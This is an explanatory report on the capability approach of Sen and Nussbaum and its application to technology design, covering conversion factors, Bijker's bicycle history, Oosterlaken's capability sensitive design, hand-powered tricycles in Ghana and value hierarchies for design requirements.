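# The capability approach in technology design and AI ethics

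## The capability approach in outline

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. Income, possessions and happiness are relevant to this judgement, but none of them determines it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a lecture at Stanford in 1979 and developed it through the 1980s, mostly with poverty and economic development in mind. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who worked with Sen for some years, later built a partial theory of justice on it. Its best-known practical result is the Human Development Index, which Sen and the economist Mahbub ul Haq devised in 1990 for the United Nations Development Programme. The index combines only longevity, schooling and income. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen thought the index crude from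 the start but came to support it because a single number could compete with GDP per head for public attention.

Philosophers mostly call the capability approach an "approach" and not a theory because Sen didn't specify which capabilities matter, how much each one counts, or how a society should distribute them. Anyone applying it to a bicycle or a piece of software has to answer those questions first.

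### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, holding a job or taking part in community life. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) counts even lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up.

Sen's standard illustration compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both have gone without food, so their nutritional functioning is the same, but their capabilities differ because only the person who is fasting could eat.

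The opportunity has to be real, not just legal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport.

Opportunities also have to be available together. A poor single parent in a country with few social services could take a job with long hours and feed the children properly, or stay at home and look after them properly, but could not do both. Sen therefore looks at the capability set, which contains all the combinations of functionings from which a person can choose one. Counting the options in the set is a poor way to measure it. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but hardly any freedom, whereas wiping out malaria in a district greatly improves what its residents can do without adding to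 their list of choices.

The main reason to aim at capabilities, rather than at the functionings people end up living, is respect for choice. Nussbaum sees a large moral difference between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes the capability for health, because only the second leaves people free to live as they like. She makes exceptions: children may have to go to school even if they don't want to, because their later capabilities depend on it, and a government must treat its citizens with respect without asking whether they want it.

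The preference for capabilities creates a practical problem because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers can see who voted but have to infer who else could have. When few people use a service, researchers cannot tell from usage figures alone whether the rest turned it down or never had a real chance to use it.

AI researchers use "capabilities" to mean what a machine can do, such as write software or prove theorems. A model can become much more capable in this sense while the people who rely on it lose capabilities in Sen's sense. From here on, this report uses "capabilities" only for people, and "abilities" or "performance" for machines.

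### The bicycle and the conversion factors

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used a bicycle to separate four easily confused things. The bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is transportation. Transportation gives the owner the capability to move about in a certain way, and moving about may bring the owner utility, in the sense of pleasure or happiness. Sen claims that the standard of living lies in capability, rather than in commodities, characteristics or utility.

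The first step, owning the bicycle, is a poor measure of the standard of living because a disabled owner may be unable to use it to get around. The last step, happiness, can also mislead. Sen imagines being unable to move around but having such a cheerful disposition that every rainbow lifts his heart. He would be happy without having a high standard of living.

A conversion factor is a condition that decides whether, and how far, a resource gives a person a capability. The literature usually sorts these factors by where they come from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through all three kinds with the bicycle:

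- Personal factors lie in the individual: physical condition, sex, intelligence, reading skill, or whether anyone ever taught this person to ride.
- Social factors lie in the surrounding society, for instance in its laws, its hierarchies, or a norm against women on bicycles.
- Environmental factors lie in the natural or built surroundings, such as climate, roads and bike paths.

Oosterlaken, in *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design*, a 2013 doctoral thesis from Delft, puts the environmental point briefly: a bicycle adds more to its owner's capabilities in the Netherlands than in the Sahara. It helps to know which kind of factor is at fault, because the remedies differ. Riding lessons will do little for a woman whose neighbours forbid her to ride. (Sen's example also takes the bicycle itself as given, although its design has a history that matters for who can ride it.)

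The goods that a capability requires also vary between societies. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, who observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would have been ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The capability at stake, appearing in public without shame, is the same in societies where it doesn't require leather shoes. Sen concludes that poverty is absolute when measured in capabilities and often relative when measured in commodities. Some of his examples show that a technology can reduce the capabilities of people who never bought it. Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car can be worse off in absolute terms than it would have been in a poorer country. Widespread ownership of refrigerators may change food shops in ways that make life harder for a household without one.

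In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark argues that the lines between the four steps are less firm than Sen implies. He draws on a survey of how ordinary South Africans think of a good life, in which the answers overlapped with both resources and happiness. Clark still prefers the capability approach to its rivals, and I would not read the survey as a refutation. It does suggest using the four steps mainly to locate where something went wrong between a good and its effect on a person's life.

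### Why not measure resources, or satisfaction?

Two arguments motivate the approach, one against each of its main rivals.

Sen's first argument is that equal resources give unequal opportunities. He aimed it at John Rawls, the political philosopher who proposed comparing people by their share of "primary goods": rights, liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. If two people have identical shares and one of them is disabled, the disabled person can do less with the same goods, for instance because many buildings are not wheelchair accessible. A wheelchair also costs money, which leaves less for everything else. An equal division of goods accounts for neither disadvantage. The problem extends beyond disability, since pregnancy, parasites, body size and metabolism all change how much food a person needs to be well nourished.

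Rawls replied that people disagree about what a good life is, so a fair state should hand out all-purpose means without judging what anyone achieves with them. Sen answered that these means are less neutral than they look, because even people who shared one idea of the good life and held the same goods would differ in their real chances of living it. Sen's answer seems right, but it does not establish which capabilities should count, and choosing them requires some of the judgements about good lives that Rawls wanted the state to avoid.

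The second argument concerns satisfaction. An adaptive preference is one that a person has lowered to fit bad circumstances. Sen's examples include the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked domestic servant and the subjugated housewife, who come to terms with their situation to survive. They may sincerely report that they are content. Anyone who allocates help by reported satisfaction will then overlook the people who have learned to expect the least.

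Sen still counts happiness as one valuable functioning among others, but it is unclear who should decide whether another person's contentment is mere adaptation. Sen describes capabilities as freedoms to live in ways people "have reason to value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three readings of that phrase from the philosophers Khader and Kosko. It could refer to what a person has in fact reasoned to be valuable, what the person would value after proper reflection or public debate, or what is valuable regardless of anyone's opinion. The first reading protects people from meddling but may allow adapted preferences to count. The third excludes those preferences but gives considerable power to whoever claims to know what is valuable.

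### Agency

In the capability approach, agency is a person's power to set goals and act on them, including goals that leave the person worse off. For example, someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice in dangerous places loses income and safety, but may have excellent reasons for doing so. Sen therefore distinguishes the freedom to achieve wellbeing from the freedom to pursue whatever one values, and argues that both should count.

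Nussbaum makes a similar objection to utilitarians, who judge actions by the pleasure and pain they produce. In an interview about animals, to whom she extends the approach, she says that utilitarians attend to "a passive state of satisfaction" and leave out agency (McCordick, *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights*). On this view, giving people a good result is different from enabling them to bring it about.

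### Nussbaum's capabilities and the threshold

Nussbaum divides capabilities according to how much of the work the person's surroundings do. Basic capabilities are the inborn faculties that make later development possible. Internal capabilities are trained or developed traits. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, who has learned to sew, acquired political skill and gained confidence. Combined capabilities are these internal ones together with the social, political and economic conditions in which a person can actually use them. When Nussbaum writes of capabilities as a political goal she means combined capabilities, and these are what Sen's definition picks out too. (Sen uses "basic capabilities" differently, for the minimum that a person needs to escape poverty.)

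A society can provide the ability to do something without the opportunity to do it, or the reverse. Many governments educate people well enough to speak about politics and then punish them for doing so. According to Nussbaum, some Indian states let anyone take part in politics, but their schools and clinics leave poor people badly equipped to do so.

Her ten central capabilities, from the text that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, are these in shortened form:

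1. **Life:** living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using one's mind in a way that education has cultivated, with freedom of expression.
5. **Emotions:** forming attachments, and loving, grieving and feeling anger without crippling fear.
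6. **Practical reason:** forming one's own idea of the good and reflecting critically on how to live.
7. **Affiliation:** living with and for others, and having the standing of an equal among them.
8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. **Play:** laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in political decisions, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms.

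Each of the ten capabilities has a threshold, the minimum level to which every person is entitled. Nussbaum argues that people who need more help to reach it should get more, regardless of talent. She leaves the exact level to democratic debate in each country, but the standard she has in mind is high enough that no country yet meets it. She has suggested that Finland may be close. She says nothing about inequalities above the threshold, which is one reason her theory of justice is only partial.

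The thresholds also limit trade-offs between capabilities. For Nussbaum, the ten capabilities differ in kind and share no common scale, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A sports star who cannot read has a shortfall in education that neither fame nor money repairs. If a government leaves some people below the threshold for health in order to raise incomes, it has wronged them even if the total benefit is large. This strong position gives little guidance to an official who cannot afford to bring everyone up to every threshold this year.

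Sen is more willing to compare. He thinks people can often agree on enough to rank some options, though he does not expect them to agree on exact weights. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. Writing *w* for that weight, one unit of literacy plus two of health is worth *w* + 2, and two of literacy plus one of health is worth 2*w* + 1. The first is larger whenever *w* is below 1, so all four prefer it. If they choose between three units of literacy and one of health, they disagree. The person whose weight is 1/2 prefers the literacy, the person whose weight is 1/3 is indifferent, and the other two prefer the health.

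Sen has refused to draw up a list of capabilities like Nussbaum's. He argues that the right selection depends on the purpose and the place, and that the people affected should choose through public reasoning rather than receive a "pre-determined canonical list" from theorists. Nussbaum answers that she offers her list as a proposal for that kind of debate. The disagreement continued when philosophers began to judge robots and AI by her ten capabilities.

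## How technical objects change what people can do

Sen's bicycle example shows why one object gives different people different opportunities, but not what the object contributes or why a well-made device sometimes improves nobody's life. Most writers on capabilities treat technology as a resource, like food or money, that conversion factors make more or less useful. A few philosophers and social scientists have tried to define its role more exactly.

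### What a capability consists of

In Oosterlaken's summary, Smith and Seward (2009) argue in *The Relational Ontology of Amartya Sen's Capability Approach* that a capability results from the interaction between a person's capacities, such as sight, strength or training, and that person's position relative to others in society, so it never lies wholly inside the person. Smith and Seward also hold that *x* causes *y* in circumstances *c*, and they reject simple laws of the form "if *a*, then *b*". A programme that works in one district may therefore fail in the next.

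Whether a capability lies inside a person or also depends on their circumstances affects what people do about a problem. *Understanding and investigating relationality in the capability approach* (Owens, Entwistle and colleagues, 2021) describes Bert, a composite character drawn from several research projects. Bert is in his fifties, lives alone in a poor former industrial town, finds only occasional work and has type 2 diabetes. His healthcare team keeps teaching and encouraging him to eat better and move more, but his weight and blood sugar hardly change. More teaching would be the obvious remedy if the capability for health lay inside Bert, but if it also depends on his income, his isolation and where he lives, the team has been working on only one part of it.

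In *Inserting Technology in the Relational Ontology of Sen's Capability Approach*, Oosterlaken (2011) argues that technical objects, which Smith and Seward do not discuss, are a third constituent of capabilities, alongside individuals and social structures. Her argument, reprinted in her dissertation, relies heavily on the work of the philosopher of technology Clive Lawson.

The argument begins with the claim that what people can do depends on their relations to things as well as to other people. An object adds to people's capabilities only as part of a network of other objects and social arrangements. A car is of little use without roads, petrol stations, traffic rules and driving schools. A phone needs a signal and the right voltage, but it also has to fit the way people live. An Amish community, for example, may keep its phone outside the house.

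Lawson distinguishes artefacts from social structure because they also have a material side. If human society disappeared overnight, the highway code would disappear with it. The physical thing we call a hammer would remain, although it would no longer be a hammer. A banknote has power because people recognise it, whereas a hammer works mainly because it is hard and heavy, and its users have to work within those physical properties.

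The step from "capabilities depend on objects" to "objects are part of capabilities" is the weakest one. Someone could accept every example and still call the car a cause of mobility rather than a part of it. Oosterlaken's practical conclusion that there are no "best technologies" to export everywhere doesn't depend on this step. She thinks many failed transfers of technology to poorer countries illustrate that conclusion.

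### Zooming in and zooming out

In her dissertation, Oosterlaken uses the theory to recommend moving back and forth between two views of the same object. "Zooming in" means looking at the details of its design, and "zooming out" means looking at the surrounding network of equipment, institutions, habits and norms. The two views suggest different remedies when a device fails to help. A development organisation can fit the design to the existing surroundings, or it can change the surroundings when it introduces the device. Oosterlaken recommends doing both where possible.

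Oosterlaken's case for zooming in began as a reply to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who had written that we care about a bicycle because it takes us places, not because of its materials, shape or colour. Oosterlaken agrees about colour but argues that shape and materials do matter, citing the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle.

In the second half of the nineteenth century, the dominant bicycle was the high-wheeled "Ordinary". Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel, and a bigger wheel made the machine faster. As makers enlarged the wheel, they had to move the saddle forward to keep the pedals within reach. They also shrank the rear wheel to save weight, to let the rider mount, and because they thought it looked better. These changes put the rider's weight almost directly above the point around which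 the machine could tip, so a bump or a sudden touch of the brake could topple it.

Roads were bad and cyclists fell often, but hardly anyone considered this a design fault. Cycling was a sport for daring young men, who raced in the parks and hoped to impress women. Manufacturers advertised that their bicycles could withstand falls. Women and older people rarely rode, and people did not think of the bicycle as transport.

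That changed when manufacturers began to regard women and older men as possible buyers. After several attempts, some unsuccessful, they arrived at the "safety bicycle", in which a chain drives the rear wheel. Because a chain allows gearing, the bicycle could be fast without being tall.

An economist could list "transportation" as a characteristic of both machines, but only one gave most women and older men a realistic way to get around. This is good evidence that design details decide whose capabilities grow, but it does not show that design does so alone, because the new design came only after manufacturers had changed their minds about who might ride. Bijker concluded that the first cycles reinforced the existing order between the sexes and that the bicycle later helped emancipate women.

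Oosterlaken admits that designers can take responsibility for only part of the world around their products. She thinks researchers can't settle in general how much design matters and have to find out case by case. That limit also applies to her proposal for capability sensitive design.

### Users, institutions and meanings

A person gains a capability by riding a safety bicycle. Many technologies also affect people who never use them, because they change institutions those people depend on. Oosterlaken mentions medical technologies that change how health care works, and information systems that change how governments operate, which may affect how much say citizens have. Cars changed the layout of American cities in ways that made it harder to commute or shop by bicycle.

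One object can also expand some people's capabilities while reducing other people's. Lawson's example is the speed bump, which gives traffic authorities more control over drivers and takes away drivers' opportunity to speed. A capability theorist would probably care more about pedestrians, whom the bump makes safer. Averaging the effects across everyone would hide these differences.

Indirect effects particularly complicate the distinction between a capability and a functioning, because they can remove the freedom to decline in practice, even if people keep it formally. The owner of a mobile phone can switch it off, but once nearly everyone has one, an employer may expect an answer during the holidays, and a person who gives up the phone may lose the chance of many jobs. Someone who dislikes Facebook's version of friendship faces a similar choice if all their friends are on it.

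The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that technology can also change what people take a capability to mean. Social networking sites gave people new ways to exercise affiliation, one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, but he argues that they also changed people's understanding of a meaningful relationship. If so, surveys of affiliation taken before and after such a site arrives may measure different things under the same name. Coeckelbergh concludes, in a passage that Oosterlaken quotes, that we should stop treating technology as a means and capabilities as its ends.

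That claim seems too strong. Both before and after the technology is introduced, an assessor can ask whether people have someone to turn to when they fall ill, even though ideas of friendship may well shift. But his example gives a good reason to distrust measures that come with the technology, such as the number of contacts on a site.

### When a poor fit becomes an injustice

People differ so much that nearly every object suits somebody badly. Oosterlaken asks when a bad fit is merely inconvenient and when it wrongs the person. She starts from the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that designers chiefly produce a "use plan", a series of actions through which someone reaches a goal with the object. Each plan relies on assumptions about the user's body, skills and surroundings. Another philosopher, Maarten Franssen, also uses this idea to analyse the statement "this is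 a good bicycle". On his analysis, the bicycle's features give a reason to ride it to anyone who wants to cycle and meets the plan's assumptions.

A person who cannot use their legs can agree that a bicycle is good and still have no reason to ride it. Oosterlaken adds a separate judgement for this situation, which is whether the object is appropriate for the person. An object is appropriate for a person in particular circumstances when its relevant features are compatible with both the person and the circumstances, so that the person has a reason to use it if it works and they reasonably want to do what that kind of object is for.

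A good object can be inappropriate for a particular person, as a sound car is for an eight-year-old who can't reach the brake. An object can also be appropriate for someone without being good. Left-handed scissors may suit a left-handed person and still be blunt, and Oosterlaken, who is left-handed, would rather use a good right-handed pair. But a design cannot be good if it is inappropriate for its intended users. For example, an ordinary knife that cuts only under a force of 100 kilograms is neither good nor appropriate.

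None of this is yet a moral judgement. Her argument for the moral step runs roughly as follows:

1. Every design assumes users with certain capacities in certain circumstances.
2. If an actual person departs far enough from these assumptions, the object does not expand that person's capabilities.
3. Justice requires that everyone have certain valuable capabilities up to a threshold.
4. So an object's poor fit can be an injustice when it deprives someone of one of those capabilities.

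The third premise, which is Nussbaum's, explains why some poor fits don't matter morally. People who lack the capacities to operate an atom bomb suffer no injustice, and making the bomb easier to use would not make it morally better. Most people would also see no injustice in a car that eight-year-olds can't drive. But wheelchair users who can't enter a government building lose access to part of public life.

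The bicycle is a harder case because moving about is a valuable capability. Oosterlaken suggests that the availability of alternatives matters, since disabled people can find other means of transport, whereas they have no alternative to their own government. She offers this as one possible factor and calls her argument incomplete. The availability of alternatives may deserve more weight, because in a town where cycling was the only affordable way to reach work, the same bicycle would be part of an unjust arrangement. No one could detect that injustice by examining the bicycle, which fits her view that the moral fault lies in the combination of object, user and circumstances.

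Traffic lights for blind people raise another question, which is whether we need the idea of capabilities to recognise the injustice. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who defends Rawls's focus on resources, thinks we don't. He says a capability theorist offers blind people extra resources to make up for their disability. In his view, a Rawlsian can give a more respectful reason for helping, which is that shared institutions suit blind people less well than others, so society owes them something for that, such as free guide dogs.

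Oosterlaken replies that capability theorists would happily add sound to the lights if that worked better. She mainly questions how Pogge knows that silent lights treat blind people worse, since the lights are physically there for everybody. Pogge could say that the resource is "safety in traffic" rather than the lights. But, as she convincingly argues, whether a person is safe depends on both what that person can see or hear and how the crossing works, which makes safety what capability theorists call a capability.

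Philosophers disagree about which shortfalls count as unjust. Suppose one person needs eight hours of work a day to feed himself and another, with a slower metabolism, needs four. Pogge sees no injustice in that. Oosterlaken put to him a case in which a community plants a tasty crop with little nutritional value on its common land, which leaves the first person undernourished. Pogge agreed that metabolism would matter in this case, because a shared institution would be biased against that person. Nussbaum and many other capability theorists are less concerned with whether an institution or a custom causes the shortfall. If a woman's neighbours forbid her to cycle, this difference could decide whether she has a claim of justice.

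### A resource, a conversion factor, or both

Haenssgen and Ariana (2017), in *The place of technology in the Capability Approach*, find that earlier authors, including Oosterlaken, mostly treat technology as a resource even when they describe it as something more. They propose two roles for technical objects. In the "generative" role, an object provides capabilities directly, as food does. They cite Sri Lankan fishermen without electricity who bought television sets, arguably because the sets showed that they belonged to a certain social group. In the "transformative" role, an object changes what other resources do for a person, as a stove changes the nutrition someone can get from food.

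A technical object is partly a resource and partly something like a conversion factor. Haenssgen and Ariana add a fourth class, technological conversion factors, to the personal, social and environmental ones. This class covers a society's practical know-how and the equipment that other equipment depends on, such as a power grid.

Haenssgen and Ariana differ most sharply from Lawson and Oosterlaken over where an object's powers come from. They argue that the social and technological context assigns an object its transformative qualities, so these qualities are not in the object itself. In one of their examples, farmers in Punjab who were used to bullocks covered the hoods of their new tractors with blankets in winter. The farmers' earlier know-how clearly shaped how they treated the machines. But the blankets could also make the engines overheat, whatever the farmers believed, which illustrates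 Lawson's point about material things.

The need for the fourth class is also doubtful. A missing phone signal could count as an environmental factor and not knowing how to dial as a personal one, so an analyst who uses all four classes may count the same obstacle twice. The transformative role is more useful because it draws attention to how a device affects everything else a person relies on.

Haenssgen and Ariana applied this to mobile phones and health care in rural Rajasthan, India, and Gansu, China, through interviews and group discussions with 89 villagers in each country. Phones helped some people get more from their local doctor. A 50-year-old man in Gansu would call to describe his illness and then ask the doctor to come. Others lived so close to a doctor that they didn't need to call. Phones could also make care worse. A private doctor in Rajasthan began telling callers to come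 to his clinic because, when he visited them, he often found a different disease from the one he expected and had brought the wrong medicine.

The people who faced these obstacles already had trouble getting care. Residents of one village without a signal borrowed phones in the next village to call ambulances and birth attendants. A 60-year-old woman with paralysis owned a phone but knew only how to answer calls and hang up, and she never called a doctor. Haenssgen and Ariana suggest that phones may help less than people expect when poverty and isolation cut people off from health care. They present this as a hypothesis, and interviews on this scale cannot show how common the pattern is. A survey of phone ownership would not show it either, because it would count the woman with paralysis simply as an owner.

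## Oosterlaken's proposal for capability sensitive design

The shape of a bicycle can affect who is able to get around, so its designers make decisions about other people's capabilities, whether they know it or not. Oosterlaken (2009), in *Design for Development*, proposed that designers make those decisions deliberately. She called this "capability sensitive design" and wanted it above all for products meant for poor people in developing countries. Capability theorists had mostly used their approach to judge existing policies and projects, but designers have to use it before a product is built and its effects are known.

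### The argument

Her argument has four steps:

1. A design can promote or damage values such as privacy, safety and justice, and designers usually have several options. Their choices therefore matter morally.
2. Design schools mainly teach students to aim at usability and satisfied users.
3. Neither is a good measure of how well someone's life is going.
4. Designers should therefore aim to expand valuable capabilities.

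The first step comes from philosophers and sociologists of technology, and Oosterlaken supports it with the history of the bicycle. Value sensitive design starts from the same step. Batya Friedman and her colleagues first developed this method for information technology. Designers work out what a value means, study the people involved, and examine how technical features help or hinder the value, moving between these three kinds of study throughout a project. Oosterlaken adapted the name and proposed that design be sensitive to capabilities.

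Her evidence for the second step is thin, consisting of two documents from universities that train industrial designers. A brochure for prospective students at Chalmers in Sweden described user satisfaction as among the most critical factors in product development, and said that comfort, pleasure and excitement were partly replacing older values such as reliability and cost. A draft research programme at Delft, her own university, stated that design should contribute to wellbeing, which it defined as "an experiential state" with satisfaction, comfort and happiness among its forms. Oosterlaken acknowledges that her conclusion assumes the two documents are representative. A student brochure is also a poor guide to what working designers do. The Delft definition supports her argument better because it makes wellbeing a matter of how people feel, the view Sen attacked with his example of the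 cheerful man who cannot move around.

For satisfaction, the third step rests on adaptive preferences. People who have learned to expect little may be pleased with a product that makes little difference to their lives. Usability fails for a different reason, as Oosterlaken's lamp example shows. An engineer who had designed lamps for poor communities told her he had come to see that lamps are ultimately not about light. They let someone walk to an outdoor toilet at night without fear, or do homework after a day of looking after the family's cattle. A usability test could show that people find the switch easily, but not whether the lamp lets them do these things.

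The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three alone. Even if satisfaction and usability are poor aims, designers could replace them with something other than capabilities.

### Capabilities, dignity and rights

The design theorist Richard Buchanan had already proposed in 2001 that design be grounded in human dignity and human rights instead. He complained that designers can discuss the principles behind their methods but struggle to say what their work is ultimately for, and that they often reduce "human-centred design" to usability.

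Oosterlaken agrees with the complaint and with most of the proposed solution. Sen had written that many human rights can be seen as rights to particular capabilities, so the proposals based on rights and on capabilities often recommend the same things. Oosterlaken prefers capabilities because she expects engineers, who already think about what a product enables people to do, to find them easier to work with than rights. For example, it is much clearer how to investigate whether a cart lets a woman reach the market than whether it respects her dignity.

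This argument is about what designers can use, and it doesn't establish which principle is more basic. Nussbaum chooses her ten capabilities because she thinks a life with human dignity requires them, so a designer who asks why these ten matter arrives at human dignity, which is also Buchanan's answer.

Oosterlaken's conversations with designers also weakened the practical argument somewhat. In her dissertation, she reports that the framework is not immediately obvious to them and takes effort to learn. Designers may ask how a "functioning" differs from the function of a product, or how a capability differs from a skill. This confusion seems to come partly from the resemblance to engineering language that was supposed to make the approach attractive.

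### Tricycles for disabled people in Ghana

Designers can take one fairly definite instruction from the capability approach: take account of how much people differ. If someone cannot ride an ordinary bicycle, an economist might conclude that they need more money or a different good. A designer can also change the bicycle, because technical artefacts are resources whose properties people can shape, within limits. Oosterlaken's main illustration is a hand-powered tricycle.

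Engineers at Delft had worked on such vehicles for years. From December 1992 to May 1995 they ran a project with organisations in India, Sri Lanka, Thailand and, to a lesser extent, Vietnam. According to van Boeijen's *Development of Tricycle Production (DTP) in Developing Countries*, the existing tricycles were unstable, heavy and badly geared, with the seat and the drive in the wrong place. They also cost too much, and workshops found them hard to build accurately. The team built two prototypes and developed the asymmetric one, mainly because it was easier to make. Each partner then produced and tested five tricycles of this design. The participants considered the ergonomics outstanding, and the Dutch team drew up a production manual with hardly any text, so that workshops could use it regardless of language or schooling. Van Boeijen described the design and the manual as only first steps.

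The later Ghanaian case went further. A local metal workshop had stopped making tricycles for lack of money. A team of industrial design students from Delft studied the workshop, the disabled people who might ride the tricycles, and the local circumstances. They learned that most disabled people were willing to work but couldn't find a job, and that disabled people begging in the street annoyed other Ghanaians. The students designed a new tricycle with a cooler in front, from which the rider could sell ice cream and other frozen products. They also planned for the workshop to build and repair the tricycles and for a company to supply the goods.

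This is a good example of zooming in and out. The cooler is a detail of the product, and the students arrived at it by asking what riders lacked besides transport. A team told only to make the tricycle more comfortable would probably not have added it. Oosterlaken credits the design with expanding several capabilities together, including mobility, earning a living, taking part in social life and self-esteem.

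However, the case can't show that the capability approach improves design, because the students had finished before Oosterlaken proposed capability sensitive design and chose their project to illustrate it. She also gives no evidence that the tricycle worked. In the 2009 article she writes that the tricycles "now also contribute" to capabilities other than mobility, and in her later chapter she adds only that a pilot followed. She does not say how many people rode one, what they earned, or whether they were still selling ice cream a year later. By comparison, Scolnik (2010) does report the number of users for a similar "small-business wheelchair" designed with a workshop in Arusha, Tanzania, though only five people tried it in a pilot that began in July 2008.

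Sales figures alone wouldn't show whether the tricycle expanded the riders' capabilities either. That assessment would also need to consider whether it gave them more choice of work or steered them into one trade that suited everybody else. The students' research gives a reason to ask, because a tricycle that turns beggars into vendors benefits passers-by as well as riders.

### The narrow and the broad use

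In her dissertation, Oosterlaken distinguishes two ways of applying the capability approach to design. In the narrow use, which she calls "capability sensitive design," designers accept capabilities as the right account of wellbeing and aim to expand them. In the broad use, they also draw on other values that capability theorists care about, chiefly agency, inclusion, participation and justice.

In the narrow use, a designer of the Asian tricycles asks whether riders can now travel and work, while in the broad use the designer also asks who had a say and whom the design leaves out. Van Boeijen defined the users as people who cannot walk but have good use of both arms, and the manual's dimensions fit people between 1.50 and 1.75 metres tall. Both limits may be sensible, but they exclude people, and a designer who looks only at the riders' gains will not notice the exclusion.

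The narrow use can add something even in a rich country. Oosterlaken cites Derksen's study of engineers who grow tissue for heart valves. Derksen found that the engineers concentrated on imitating the natural valve, and argued that they should think more about whether patients could play sports or go through a pregnancy. Engineers who considered those activities might build a different valve. Derksen did not use the capability approach, so this is another case that Oosterlaken interprets in those terms afterwards. Oosterlaken also counts as a narrow use the work of Murphy and Gardoni, who describe the risks of infrastructure as threats to capabilities.

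The most ambitious version of the broad use comes from the design scholar Andy Dong, who writes about public buildings. He argues that citizens should have the capability to design, rather than just take part in a process led by professionals. For this they need information, knowledge, abstraction, evaluation, participation and authority. Training is not enough without authority, because people who have learned to draw plans still can't shape their town if officials ignore them. Dong would add control over the design and production of civic buildings to Nussbaum's tenth capability, control over one's environment. Oosterlaken thinks the same reasoning applies to technical artefacts in general.

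Dong asks that people have the opportunity to take part in design, which doesn't oblige them to use it. Hardly anyone wants to help design their kettle, and people can leave such products to someone else. It is harder to say what authority over design would mean for a product that a company sells in forty countries.

The two uses can conflict. Residents might help design a building that serves them badly, and an expert might design a good one without consulting them. The urban researchers Frediani and Boano therefore warn against treating process and product as alternatives, and Oosterlaken agrees that the two uses should often go together. She does not say which should take priority when a fair process leads to a worse result.

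### When people do not use what they have gained

When a product gives people a real opportunity and they ignore it, a capability theorist needs to know why before deciding whether the product failed, whereas a company would normally call it a failure. The reason matters because the point of aiming at capabilities is to leave people free to decline. Some opportunities, such as being able to leave by an emergency exit, are also worth having even though people rarely use them.

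Oosterlaken accepts this but thinks that massive non-use should make a designer suspicious. She considers two explanations. The designer may have misjudged what matters to people, so that they have the opportunity but don't care about it. Or an unforeseen obstacle may have kept them from ever having the capability. In the first case, the designer should work on something else. In the second, the aim may be right and the designer needs to find the obstacle. To find out which explanation is correct, the designer has to talk to people who don't use the product, and these are the people a company is least likely to have records of.

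The same distinction applies to technology that steers behaviour. Some products push people into acting in a healthy or safe way instead of only making it possible. A car that does not start until the driver fastens the seat belt, for example, makes more people travel safely by taking away the choice. Oosterlaken thinks designers should be wary of such products because designing them may show too little respect for people's agency.

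Oosterlaken doesn't reject them outright. Nussbaum allows that some capabilities, such as health, matter so much to all the others that society may sometimes promote the functioning itself, within limits that respect liberty. And if people's preferences are adaptive, reflecting what they have learned to put up with, a designer need not satisfy every one of them. But a designer who too readily calls other people's preferences adaptive ends up overruling them, which Oosterlaken considers a particular danger when designers work for people in another culture. She offers no rule for balancing these concerns and doubts that anyone could give one without the details of a case.

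A designer could still make some progress by asking what a user loses by refusing. An app that reminds someone to take a walk leaves the decision to that person. If an insurer raises the premium of everyone who ignores the reminder, that person has much less freedom to decide, even though the app looks the same.

### From a capability to a design requirement

Oosterlaken takes two difficulties from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft who has written about designing for wellbeing. The first, which she calls the epistemological challenge, concerns what designers can know. They need to know what wellbeing consists of for the users and how a product that does not exist yet will affect it. They then have to turn that knowledge into requirements precise enough to build from.

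Nussbaum's list helps only a little with the first task. Her capabilities are deliberately abstract, because people in different places realise play or affiliation in different ways. A designer still has to find out what affiliation means for the people in question. Oosterlaken agrees with Van de Poel that market surveys are not enough, and recommends ethnographic research, the close study of how people live.

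She also suggests that designers can usually concentrate on direct users, because they can't foresee every effect and it is doubtful that they have a duty to improve everyone else's lives. The duty not to harm others is stronger, so designers must consider non-users whom a product could hurt, as a badly built bridge could. This is a reasonable limit on one person's responsibility, but it leaves out some of the most important effects of cars and mobile phones, which came from millions of people adopting them rather than from any single design.

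For the second task, Oosterlaken borrows the "value hierarchy" that van de Poel (2013) proposed to engineers in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute (2018), the engineer first translates a value into norms and then translates the norms into design requirements. Each layer serves the one above. In van de Poel's example of housing for hens, the value is animal welfare, one of the norms is enough living space, and the requirement is at least 1,100 square centimetres of usable area for each hen.

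Oosterlaken proposes putting a capability at the top and gives two examples, which the table sets beside the hens.

| Layer | Hen housing | Malaria test | Walker for older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value or central capability | Animal welfare | Bodily health | Affiliation |
| More concrete capability | (none) | Being free of malaria | Moving around |
| Norm | Enough living space | A simple, clear interface | A comfortable temporary seat |
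| Requirement | At least 1,100 cm² per hen | Still to be specified | Still to be specified |

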